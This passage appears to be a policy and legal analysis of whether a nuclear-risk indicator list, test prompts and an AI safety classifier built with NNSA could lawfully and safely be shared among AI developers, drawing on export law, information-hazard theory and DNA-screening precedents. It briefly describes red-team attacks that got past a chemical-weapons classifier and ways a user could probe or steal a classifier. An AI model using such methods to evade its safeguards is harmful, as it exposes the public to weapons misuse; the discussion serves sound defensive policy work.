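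The department's regulations, whose current text is in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, narrow the definition, which read literally would cover a school lesson on power reactors. Unauthorised release of the information must also be reasonably expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director of the department's Office of Classification considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or would-be nuclear states, and whether the public would benefit from having it. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are presumed secret, while basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of production processes are presumed open.

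An indicator list could fall on either side of that line. A warning sign such as "the user asks how to design a bomb" reveals nothing sensitive, but one that named a technical question only a weapon-maker would ask might reveal a critical step.

The regulations are less clear about indicators that a company devises itself. According to a 2019 copy of the definitions on LegalFix, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director decides. Yet only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. A company and the government could therefore disagree about whether indicators compiled from textbooks were secret before the Secretary acted.

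### The Progressive case

A federal court tested the doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used interviews and public material to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

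In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the facts in its article. The government accepted that some were public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The judge sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available, and wrote that the author had needed expertise to recognise the relevant public facts and put them together.

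Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide because building the bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court or legislature could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to an irreversible nuclear war.

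No higher court decided whether Judge Warren was right. After newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Warren's ruling is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

Even so, his reasoning applies closely to an indicator list. Morland, an outsider, had to guess which public facts mattered, whereas NNSA's experts know, so their selection could reveal more than his even if every item on the list had already been published.

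Someone who communicates or receives Restricted Data commits a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to injure it or to benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren largely assumed this "reason to believe" once he had found the information potentially harmful. An AI company would find it hard to deny having such reason, because it would have described the list as a defence against nuclear proliferation.

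### Controls on unclassified information

A document can be unclassified and still be illegal to pass on. One such category is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022), information must meet five conditions to belong to it:

- It is government information, which includes facts the government gives to a private company.
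- It concerns the government's nuclear defence programmes.
- It deals with the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security of those facilities or their material, or weapons information that was once Restricted Data.
- Its unauthorised release could significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, or of theft, diversion or sabotage.
- It is not exempt, as basic science is.

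The third condition makes the category narrower than its name suggests. An indicator that NNSA based on declassified weapons information might qualify. An indicator based on physics that was never secret would not qualify as weapons information, but it might still fall within the category if it concerned the security of a nuclear site.

Anyone who thinks a document they hold may contain UCNI must have a trained official review it before it leaves their organisation. A violation could cost up to $278,786 under the 2022 edition, and the law also provides for criminal penalties.

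Export rules also apply, and three departments administer them. The Department of Energy's Part 810 regulation controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists reprocessing spent fuel, producing heavy water and transferring technology for such work among the covered activities. Public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. The State Department controls technical data about weapons and other defence articles, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses.

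A list of nuclear indicators could be subject to more than one of these systems. An item about reprocessing might fall under Part 810, and an item about the weapon itself under the State Department's rules. Part 810 doesn't cover exports that the State or Commerce Department has authorised, so a company would first have to work out which department to ask. A document that isn't UCNI may still carry an export marking. A training presentation by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treats any technology that is not publicly available as export controlled information.

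### Who could receive the list

#### A US rival

If the list is an ordinary unclassified document and only US citizens will read it, these nuclear and export rules would not stop Anthropic from passing it to another American developer. Anthropic would still have to follow any conditions NNSA attached when it handed over the list, and only NNSA could waive them. Antitrust law raises separate questions about exchanges between competitors.

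If the list is UCNI, each recipient must need it for official duties or other government-authorised work. An employee of an AI company would qualify most easily if the company had a formal agreement with the government, such as a cooperative research agreement. Once that is in place, NNSA need not approve every transfer, because a person with routine access may decide that someone else meets the requirements and pass the information on. Someone who does not meet them can apply to NNSA for limited access, but may not share what they receive with anyone.

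This may explain why Anthropic wrote about other developers building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", since a rival with its own partnership would already have the formal agreement.

If the list contains Restricted Data, anyone at the rival who reads it would need a security clearance and the department's approval. The regulations on both Restricted Data and UCNI forbid officials to impose the controls in order to restrain competition, so the government may not use either category to protect Anthropic's lead.

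#### A US firm with foreign staff

AI companies employ many engineers from abroad, and giving one of them controlled technology can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The Department of Energy (2019) explained in a presentation on Part 810 that the destination of an export can be within the United States if the recipient is a foreign national. The Commerce Department has a similar rule, which treats the technology as exported to the country of the person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Export Control Overview* (2020).

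Export rules generally treat permanent residents (green-card holders) like U.S. citizens. Brookhaven National Laboratory doesn't count them, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign nationals, but it does count staff on H-1B work visas. The rules for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) instead separate citizens from all non-citizens. Non-citizens can have access, but under eCFR's *Access limitations*, the Secretary of Energy may add further controls for them. Export rules might therefore allow a green-card holder to read an indicator list while the UCNI rules still prevent it.

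NNSA could give permission under Part 810 and the UCNI rules, and the State or Commerce Department could license what falls under their own rules. A company could avoid much of this process by letting only a few US citizens see the list. Engineers outside that group would then have to maintain the classifier without knowing why it flags what it flags.

#### A European developer

Sending the list to a company such as Mistral would be an ordinary export. Part 810 could be the easiest rule to satisfy. NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) states that US companies may send certain controlled nuclear technology to 51 destinations without advance approval, although they must report what they send. Anthropic would have to check that both the country and the information qualify.

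That general permission covers only Part 810. Technical data about a weapon could still need a State Department licence, and a European who wanted to read UCNI would need NNSA to approve the activity they wanted it for. Anthropic could not arrange a transfer of Restricted Data at all without the US government. Moving the information to Formerly Restricted Data, the category for the military use of nuclear weapons, would not help, because the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* notes that the same limits on sending it to other countries apply. A French developer might have more success asking its own government, which has nuclear weapons experts, to write a list.

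#### A Chinese developer

Part 810 requires specific authorisation, a stricter procedure, for countries that are not generally authorised. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) kept China in this group, so a company would need the Secretary of Energy's approval for a transfer to China covered by Part 810. It might also need a State or Commerce Department licence.

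Approval seems unlikely for a list meant to identify weapons work. If the list contained Restricted Data, sending it to China without permission would also come close to the crime in the Atomic Energy Act, since "an advantage to any foreign nation" is enough. American companies that employ Chinese citizens on work visas face the same difficulty internally.

#### The public

Publishing the list would give it to all of these recipients at once, so every control on it would have to be lifted or found not to apply. An official trained to review UCNI could determine that the list contained none. If the list contained Restricted Data, the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security would have to declassify that information. Anyone, including Anthropic or a rival, can propose declassification in writing.

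In 1996 the Department of Energy published *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an unclassified booklet to help government and industry staff notice nuclear secrets in unmarked files. Such a list can therefore be public if it is general enough. But the booklet's readers were supposed to send anything doubtful to an expert, so a general list was enough. NNSA's list has to separate weapons work from coursework and news, and the details that help it do this better may be the ones the department would refuse to release.

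### Whether a classifier inherits the control

Anthropic could try to avoid these problems by sharing the classifier but not the list. The department's definitions leave only limited room for this, because they treat information as facts or knowledge, separate from the medium that holds it. Facts from a controlled list therefore stay controlled when they are encoded in a model's weights. But a classifier trained on the list isn't necessarily controlled. That depends largely on whether someone who has the classifier could recover the facts.

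If a classifier runs on written instructions, a reviewer could check it for controlled information by reading them. It is much harder to tell whether trained weights would reveal any. The UCNI rules address this uncertainty by requiring a review of any product that may "contain or reveal" controlled information, and they define a document as any physical medium on which information is recorded. If the list is UCNI, Anthropic would be wise to have the classifier reviewed before sharing a copy.

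Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer could prevent the model from revealing the secrets, only its outputs might be secret. They were writing about chatbots, but if the same distinction applies to classifiers, Anthropic would take less legal risk by running one as a service than by giving away its weights. A service that returned only "concerning" or "benign" would disclose very little with each answer. It is harder to say whether thousands of such answers could together communicate Restricted Data, and the Progressive case, which concerned a magazine article, does not settle this.

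The legal status of the test prompts is also unclear. Anthropic generated them, which suggests they are private information, but it worked from NNSA's examples in a joint project. The UCNI rules cover information produced "by or for" the government, so they could arguably cover the prompts. A prompt about radiotherapy is harmless, but a concerning one might imply a controlled fact. The government's argument about combining facts could also apply to the whole set, so Anthropic might be free to share any one prompt but not all of them.

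If the government tried to stop a company from publishing an indicator list or classifier, the company could invoke the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. On that view, the government could restrict a classifier's weights more easily than a written list, although the list would be easier to misuse.

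A company sending a classifier's weights abroad would also have to check the newer US export controls on AI models, which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, discussed in 2026. Those controls may cover classifiers as well as large chatbots, particularly if the classifier is a version of Claude.

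## Weighing what a list or classifier could reveal

A lawful transfer can still do harm, because the company that receives a nuclear risk indicator list might lose or publish it, or someone might steal it. The damage would depend on what readers could learn from the list, which is hard to judge because many of its topics may already appear in textbooks.

### How a list of public facts can be dangerous

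Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. The attention hazards that worry the Frontier Model Forum can arise even from facts that are already public.

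NNSA could keep most data hazards out of a list by describing each warning sign broadly and omitting technical values. The attention hazard would be harder to remove, because the list's purpose is to pick out the topics that matter. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find the most promising ones. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions could help the adversary.

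Suppose a library covers 10,000 nuclear topics, 50 of them matter to a weapon-maker, and a newcomer needs a day to look into each. Going through them all would take about 27 years, but someone with a list of the 50 would need less than two months. These numbers are invented, and the saving would be much smaller for a trained physicist, who could quickly dismiss most of the topics.

A collection can also reveal things that none of its items reveals alone. Two topics listed together may suggest a connection. If NNSA ranked its indicators, readers could see which steps its experts find most telling and might guess from the gaps what the agency does not watch for. The government made a similar argument about combining public facts in the *Progressive* case. But the article at issue, by Howard Morland, explained how the parts of a hydrogen bomb work together, whereas a list of warning signs need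 not explain anything.

Keeping the list secret does not remove the attention hazard entirely. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Anthropic's announcement already disclosed that NNSA compiled such a list, so anyone who wants a weapon can learn that there is a list worth stealing.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. The hazard from an indicator list depends largely on who reads it. A state with its own weapons scientists could write a similar list, and would mainly learn what American chatbots screen for. A small group of amateurs would gain more from the selection of topics, but would still have no fissile material.

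### What a leak of each thing would expose

A leak of the working method would do the least damage, because the outline is already public and the rest is mostly procedure. Bostrom uses "template hazard" for the risk that someone copies a harmful process or example, but this method is for building a safeguard. The main thing to avoid would be using real indicators as examples when describing it.

A leaked indicator list would show in plain words which indicators NNSA chose. The agency could revise the list, but the underlying physics would not change, so old copies would remain informative for years. NNSA presumably left out its most sensitive knowledge because it wrote the list for a private company's staff. That would limit the damage, but letting a few employees read the list doesn't mean NNSA judged it safe for the public.

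The test prompts are harder to assess. Most of the benign ones could be published without harm. The concerning ones would show what NNSA's experts expect a weapon-maker to ask, and a pair of similar questions with different labels would show where those experts separate benign from concerning. Anthropic describes the test material as "synthetic exchanges", which may mean that some items include replies. If so, a leak could expose dangerous answers as well as questions. Any leak would also spoil the prompts as a test, because a developer could train a classifier on them and get a misleadingly high score.

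Access to a running classifier is easier to contain. The operator can see who is using it, limit queries and cancel a stolen password. A patient user might still work out some of what it looks for, especially if it returned a numerical score instead of a label. But the operator would have a chance to notice, and nothing would circulate after access ended.

Someone who stole the classifier's weights could immediately find out how it labels any text, and could perhaps recover some of the examples Anthropic trained it on. Anthropic could train a replacement but could not recall the stolen copies.

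It is unclear whether leaking the list or the classifier's weights would be worse. An amateur can read a list, but would need some technical skill to learn anything from the weights. A foreign intelligence service would have that skill, and might value a working copy of the classifier more than a list of topics that its own experts could have written.

### A published guide to nuclear secrets

The Department of Energy's public booklet of indicators of nuclear secrets shows roughly what a less sensitive list looks like. The July 2005 edition was for officials who write or review classified documents, especially those deciding whether to declassify old files. Congress had required agencies to check such files page by page for nuclear secrets, unless the files were highly unlikely to contain any. Many of the reviewers worked outside the department and lacked its experts' training.

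The booklet begins with the law and the markings found on secret documents, then covers subjects that may involve secrets, including weapon design, nuclear material production and stockpile size. Three lists fill most of the second half. The longest pairs words and phrases with the broad subject in which each is sensitive. Another names sites and organisations, and the third names people who often appear in records of the nuclear programme.

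A few terms are specific enough that a reviewer should refer any document containing them to the department. Most matter only in context, and a reviewer can ignore them in unrelated passages. If the context is unclear, the reviewer should refer the document rather than guess. The department said the booklet would not help readers determine what was classified. It also wrote that it would rather receive a hundred needless referrals than see one secret released by mistake.

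A chatbot company could not afford so many needless referrals, because it would have to pay someone to read the conversations of students, engineers and people discussing the news. The booklet is therefore weak evidence that the government could safely publish a list precise enough for a classifier.

### A safety model turned round

A case from chemistry gives more reason for caution. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes an experiment that Ekins, Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues published in 2022. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which designs drugs with AI. The company had a program that proposed new molecules, using models that predicted their effects in the body. The program normally rewarded activity against a disease and penalised toxicity.

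A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to speak about misuse. To prepare, the team changed the program to reward toxicity as well as activity. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data, and new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic.

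The team did not make or test any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug discovery, therefore treats the experiment as proof that such a system is easy to redirect, and draws no conclusion about whether the new molecules are toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, was less impressed, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already has enough chemical weapons.

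The team published the result but showed some details of the method only to the journal's reviewers. The Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission, and the editor and reviewers then removed further details. In response to the article, the White House and other government bodies sent Ekins invitations, and the FBI called him. The article prompted the discussion of misuse that the team wanted, but Ekins still asks whether they should have published it.

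Like the toxicity models, a nuclear classifier contains a judgement about what is dangerous. Someone with a private copy could use it for a purpose its makers did not intend, which is a reason to guard the weights more closely than the method. But a nuclear classifier would be much less useful to someone trying to find a design that works. A toxicity model predicts a physical property, so its scores are evidence of whether a molecule would work as a poison, whereas a nuclear classifier predicts whether experts would find a conversation worrying, and a worrying conversation can be full of technical mistakes.

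### More holders, more chances of a leak

The risk also grows with the number of companies that hold the material. If each of N holders has the same yearly probability p of a leak, and the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Nobody has published a leak probability for an AI company, so the table uses two invented values. The six holders could be the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the twenty could be a wider group that includes foreign developers.

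| Holders | One year, p = 2% | Five years, p = 2% | One year, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 11% | 45% | 3% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 10% |

Twenty holders would each have to cut their yearly risk of a leak to about 0.1% to keep the combined risk at the 2% of a single holder. The combined risk would be somewhat lower than the table shows because real leaks would not be fully independent. For example, one breach at a cloud provider could affect several companies. Companies would also differ in how careful they are, and one holder with a 20% risk would add more danger than five holders with 2% each. The developer with the weakest safeguards has the most to gain from the list but may also have the weakest security.

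Sharing only the working method would not necessarily avoid this problem. If six companies followed the method and NNSA gave each a list, the lists would probably overlap heavily, and any one company could leak much the same content. If one operator ran a classifier for everyone, only that operator would hold it, but a thief would then know exactly which organization to target.

A holder might also release the material on purpose, wrongly believing that this would make the world better. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why a group is prone to this mistake. In their model, any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, V*, so each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, nobody should act,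 but the action goes ahead if even one person's estimate is above zero.

Suppose that V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 65% with six and 97% with twenty. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though no one is selfish and each person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

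An AI company could make this mistake by releasing a classifier's weights so that academics could improve it, or by printing some of the test prompts in a technical paper. It would not help if the other five holders had considered the same step and rejected it. The danger is smaller in practice than in the model, because contracts and the law on nuclear information would deter most companies, and the holders could talk to one another first.

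Bostrom and colleagues give the *Progressive* article as a historical example. They write that only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and that all four had kept it secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, and decided that the benefit of publishing outweighed the help it might give other countries. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the decision was wrong.

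Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a group should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to compare reasons with the others before deciding, but this can fail if the information is too dangerous to share. Another is to require a higher estimated benefit as the group grows. If errors are normally distributed, as in the example, and the true value is equally likely to be good or bad, the best threshold rises from 0.54 for two people to 1 for four.

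People can also leave the decision to an institution or a vote. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen articles for dangerous content after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons. Holders of the nuclear list could similarly agree to publish nothing from it without NNSA's consent. Requiring every holder to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic holder could block a release that would do good.

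### What secrecy would cost

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress began with individuals who defied the authorities of their day, and that the principle of conformity could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that such people may have been lucky, or that societies were once so deferential that a little recklessness helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply on an online forum, emphasises this concession.

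Whistle-blowers are a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that such a vote might have to include outsiders affected by the decision. A strict duty to follow the other holders would also silence an employee who found that a company was using the nuclear classifier to watch journalists. But the employee could expose the misuse without releasing the list, so protecting whistle-blowers does not require publishing the indicators.

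Secrecy can also hide poor work. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a secretive organisation gain status from what they know and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought a country would be militarily stronger if it were open in peacetime, even if its rivals were not. Bostrom notes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

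Anthropic and NNSA wrote the test for the nuclear classifier, ran it and reported that the classifier had done well. With access restricted, nobody else can check whether the prompts were realistic, whether the labels were right, or whether the indicators single out people of certain nationalities or professions. Sharing the list and classifier with other developers would increase the chance of a leak, but it would also let more engineers look for mistakes.

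The Frontier Model Forum requires experts to review anything its nuclear programme publishes, which offers some protection against an over-optimistic release. If the Forum's members also accepted the reviewers' decisions about their own publications, the most optimistic member could no longer decide for the rest. However, the Forum promises this review only for its public releases. The promise would not cover one member privately sharing the list with another, even though that would add another company that could leak it.

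## What biology and chemistry have shared, and how

Several groups already share safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. AI companies exchange test material through the Frontier Model Forum, DNA companies check orders against common databases, and governments publish lists of chemicals that can be turned into weapons. How far this applies to nuclear conversations depends on how much of the information is a state secret, whether an attacker has to buy something physical, and how many innocent people the screening affects.

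### Biological resources at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest precedent, because its members are the companies that would probably share a nuclear classifier first. In March 2025 they signed an agreement that lets them exchange sensitive safety information. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

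The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could come from an honest researcher or from an attacker. The resources cover biology and computer security, and include documents on emerging practices for what a model should answer and datasets for evaluating models. These datasets resemble the test prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples.

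The Forum said it hoped to share more about these resources later in 2026. By 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed new briefs on biological tools used by AI agents and on testing models in several languages, but no title that matched these resources. The Forum has not described the results of the exchange in detail either. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gives no example. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The precedent therefore shows that rival developers can produce sensitive test material together, but not how much misuse this has prevented.

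The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, proposes sorting the information from a biological safety test into three tiers. Companies can publish the research question, general methods and main findings. They should share fully specified threat models and detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses to themselves. The tier can change with the result, because a test that finds a serious danger is more sensitive than one that finds nothing.

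If developers applied the same tiers to nuclear safeguards, they would publish the working method. The indicator list is similar to a detailed threat model, so they would probably share it with a trusted network. The test prompts would start as a private dataset, although the Forum's work on dual-use prompts suggests that companies can develop such datasets jointly.

Even material without state secrets can need a long review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, from June 2025, describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The dataset, a tool for using it and the related papers had to wait for an information hazard review.

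### Whether anyone has shared a biological or chemical classifier

No developer appears to have announced that it gave a rival a classifier built specifically for biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has come close by publishing much of its method in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on the threats it should guard against, and drew on an expert workshop that the Forum organised. The public version of the report omits details that might help attackers.

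Anthropic also let outsiders attack an earlier version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each. Anthropic warned that the version it deployed was a different, smaller system and might be less robust. Still, the challenge showed that a company can have outsiders test a classifier without giving them a copy, and a company could do the same with a nuclear classifier.

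Some general safety classifiers are already public. Meta lets anyone download Llama Guard, a family of models that label conversations by type of harm. Llama Guard 3 has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a developer can screen for nuclear misuse without asking NNSA or Anthropic. But Meta's short public definition of that category contains none of the specialist judgement that NNSA supplied, and would do little to help the model distinguish a reactor engineer's questions from a weapon-maker's.

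OpenAI has released a more flexible kind of classifier. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, classify text according to a policy the user writes. A company could run one on its own machines with a confidential list of indicators as the policy. Only the list would then need protection, so deciding whether to share a classifier would largely mean deciding whether to share the list.

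This work is easier in biology because companies can hire much of the expertise they need. Private consultants and university scientists can write realistic questions about pathogens and grade the answers. Much of the equivalent nuclear expertise is classified.

### How DNA companies check orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A researcher who wants to study a protein, for example, sends in the genetic sequence that encodes it and receives the DNA within days. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, each order gives the company useful information about what the customer wants and who the customer is.

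Screening software compares the ordered DNA sequence with a database of dangerous ones, typically from pathogens or toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert reviews the order and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or contact the authorities.

A group of leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to do this in the same way. Its members follow a published protocol for checking both orders and customers. They also share a database, which they need because governments list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, not by sequence, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains. Somebody has to decide which stretches of genetic code make an organism dangerous and which it shares with harmless relatives. In 2025 the IGSC spun out the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium to work on this with a wider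 group of experts.

NNSA's list fills a similar gap between a public prohibition and a working test.

The IGSC has shown that competitors can maintain a common protocol and database for many years, but the arrangement has weaknesses. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that membership is voluntary, that some companies stay out, and that the software raises many false alarms, which experts must review at considerable cost. Each company also sees only the orders it receives, just as an AI company sees only its own part of a project that someone divides among several companies' chatbots.

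A DNA company can tolerate more mistakes, however, because its customers expect to wait for delivery and usually work for an institution that the company can contact. A chatbot user expects an answer in seconds and may have given only an email address.

#### An open screening tool

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, took a more open approach. It released the Common Mechanism, free screening software with public code, in May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The software checks whether a genetic sequence contains features that experts have marked as dangerous and whether its closest relatives are regulated organisms. It then clears matches that come from common, harmless genes. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation also uses a later step to remove false alarms.

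Open code lets a small company screen its orders without paying for a licence and lets outside scientists look for errors, but it also lets an attacker study the software. IBBIS can accept that risk more easily than NNSA could, partly because the organisms and toxins it screens for are already on public lists. An attacker who studies the software must also still persuade a company to make the DNA, whereas someone who learned how to get past a nuclear classifier would receive the answer immediately.

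### Matching without showing the list

SecureDNA, a free screening service from a Swiss foundation, hides both the customer's DNA order and the list of dangerous sequences it is checked against. DNA companies want orders hidden because a customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, and the foundation wants the list hidden because a detailed one could be an information hazard.

The service cuts an order into short stretches and turns each into a number, x. In simplified form, the matching then works as follows:

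1. The DNA company chooses a random secret number, r, and sends xʳ to SecureDNA's key servers.
2. The servers raise what they receive to their own secret power, k, and return the result.
3. The company removes r, which leaves xᵏ.
4. The company sends xᵏ to a database that holds hᵏ for every dangerous stretch h. If the two values are equal, the order contains a dangerous stretch.

The third step works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

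(xʳ)ᵏ = (xᵏ)ʳ

The calculation uses a form of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards is impractical. The key servers don't know r, so they can't recover x, and the company can't read the database because it doesn't know k. SecureDNA also divides k among several servers, so a thief who broke into one would not obtain the whole key.

The same arrangement could let an AI company check its users' messages for nuclear indicators without seeing the indicators or revealing the messages to NNSA or Anthropic, but it can match only identical items. Two sentences with the same meaning but different wording would produce unrelated numbers. SecureDNA can prepare for small changes in a sequence by adding likely variants to its database in advance, but no database could hold every phrasing of a question about weapon design.

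Cryptographers have methods for running a whole model on encrypted text, but these require too much extra computing to be practical for large language models handling heavy traffic. Even perfect encryption would not conceal the answers, so the operator would still have to limit queries.

Encrypted matching may be more useful for the narrower job of checking whether two AI companies have banned the same email address or payment card for suspected weapons work, without either company revealing its other customers. This would make it harder for a blocked user to move to a rival unnoticed, but it would not tell either company what to look for in a conversation.

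### From voluntary screening to US rules

The US government took sixteen years to move from advice on DNA screening to a rule with penalties. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first voluntary guidance to 2010. A White House framework issued in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether they had done so.

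The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who spends federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

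The new rules also make the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and for testing screening tools by attacking them. A DNA company can then use any tool that NIST has verified, without needing its own specialists to decide what is dangerous or its own arrangement with a security agency.

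NNSA could take on a similar role by testing the nuclear classifiers that companies built or bought and confirming which ones performed well enough, without giving its list to every company. It would need staff for this, and NIST's experience may be a warning. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University told the journal that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not receive the money.

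In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She also called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

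The largest gap is the private market, where a laboratory that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. NTI notes that the policy's preamble says responsible firms must compete with others that skip safeguards. An open letter in *GEN* asks Congress to make screening mandatory, and two bipartisan bills would extend it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions on access to the US market could also lead foreign companies to screen, because they would want to keep their American customers.

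Years of voluntary screening by the DNA companies therefore produced the protocol, database and software that a rule could build on, but did not bring in the firms least interested in taking part. A voluntary exchange of nuclear safeguards through the Forum would probably have the same limit.

DNA specialists also see risks in transparency. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker should not easily be able to find out which suppliers might let an order through. A public register of AI companies that use the nuclear classifier would reassure the public and put pressure on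 other companies to adopt it, but it would also help a weapon-maker work out which chatbots lack it.

### How Microsoft handled a flaw in the screening

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that DNA screening software could miss certain dangerous orders. Publishing the flaw might have helped an attacker, but the companies needed to know about it to fix it.

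The team presented an early paper at a workshop that October. The Tech (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised them at the workshop not to distribute it. The team approached the leaders of two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and then brought in makers of screening software.

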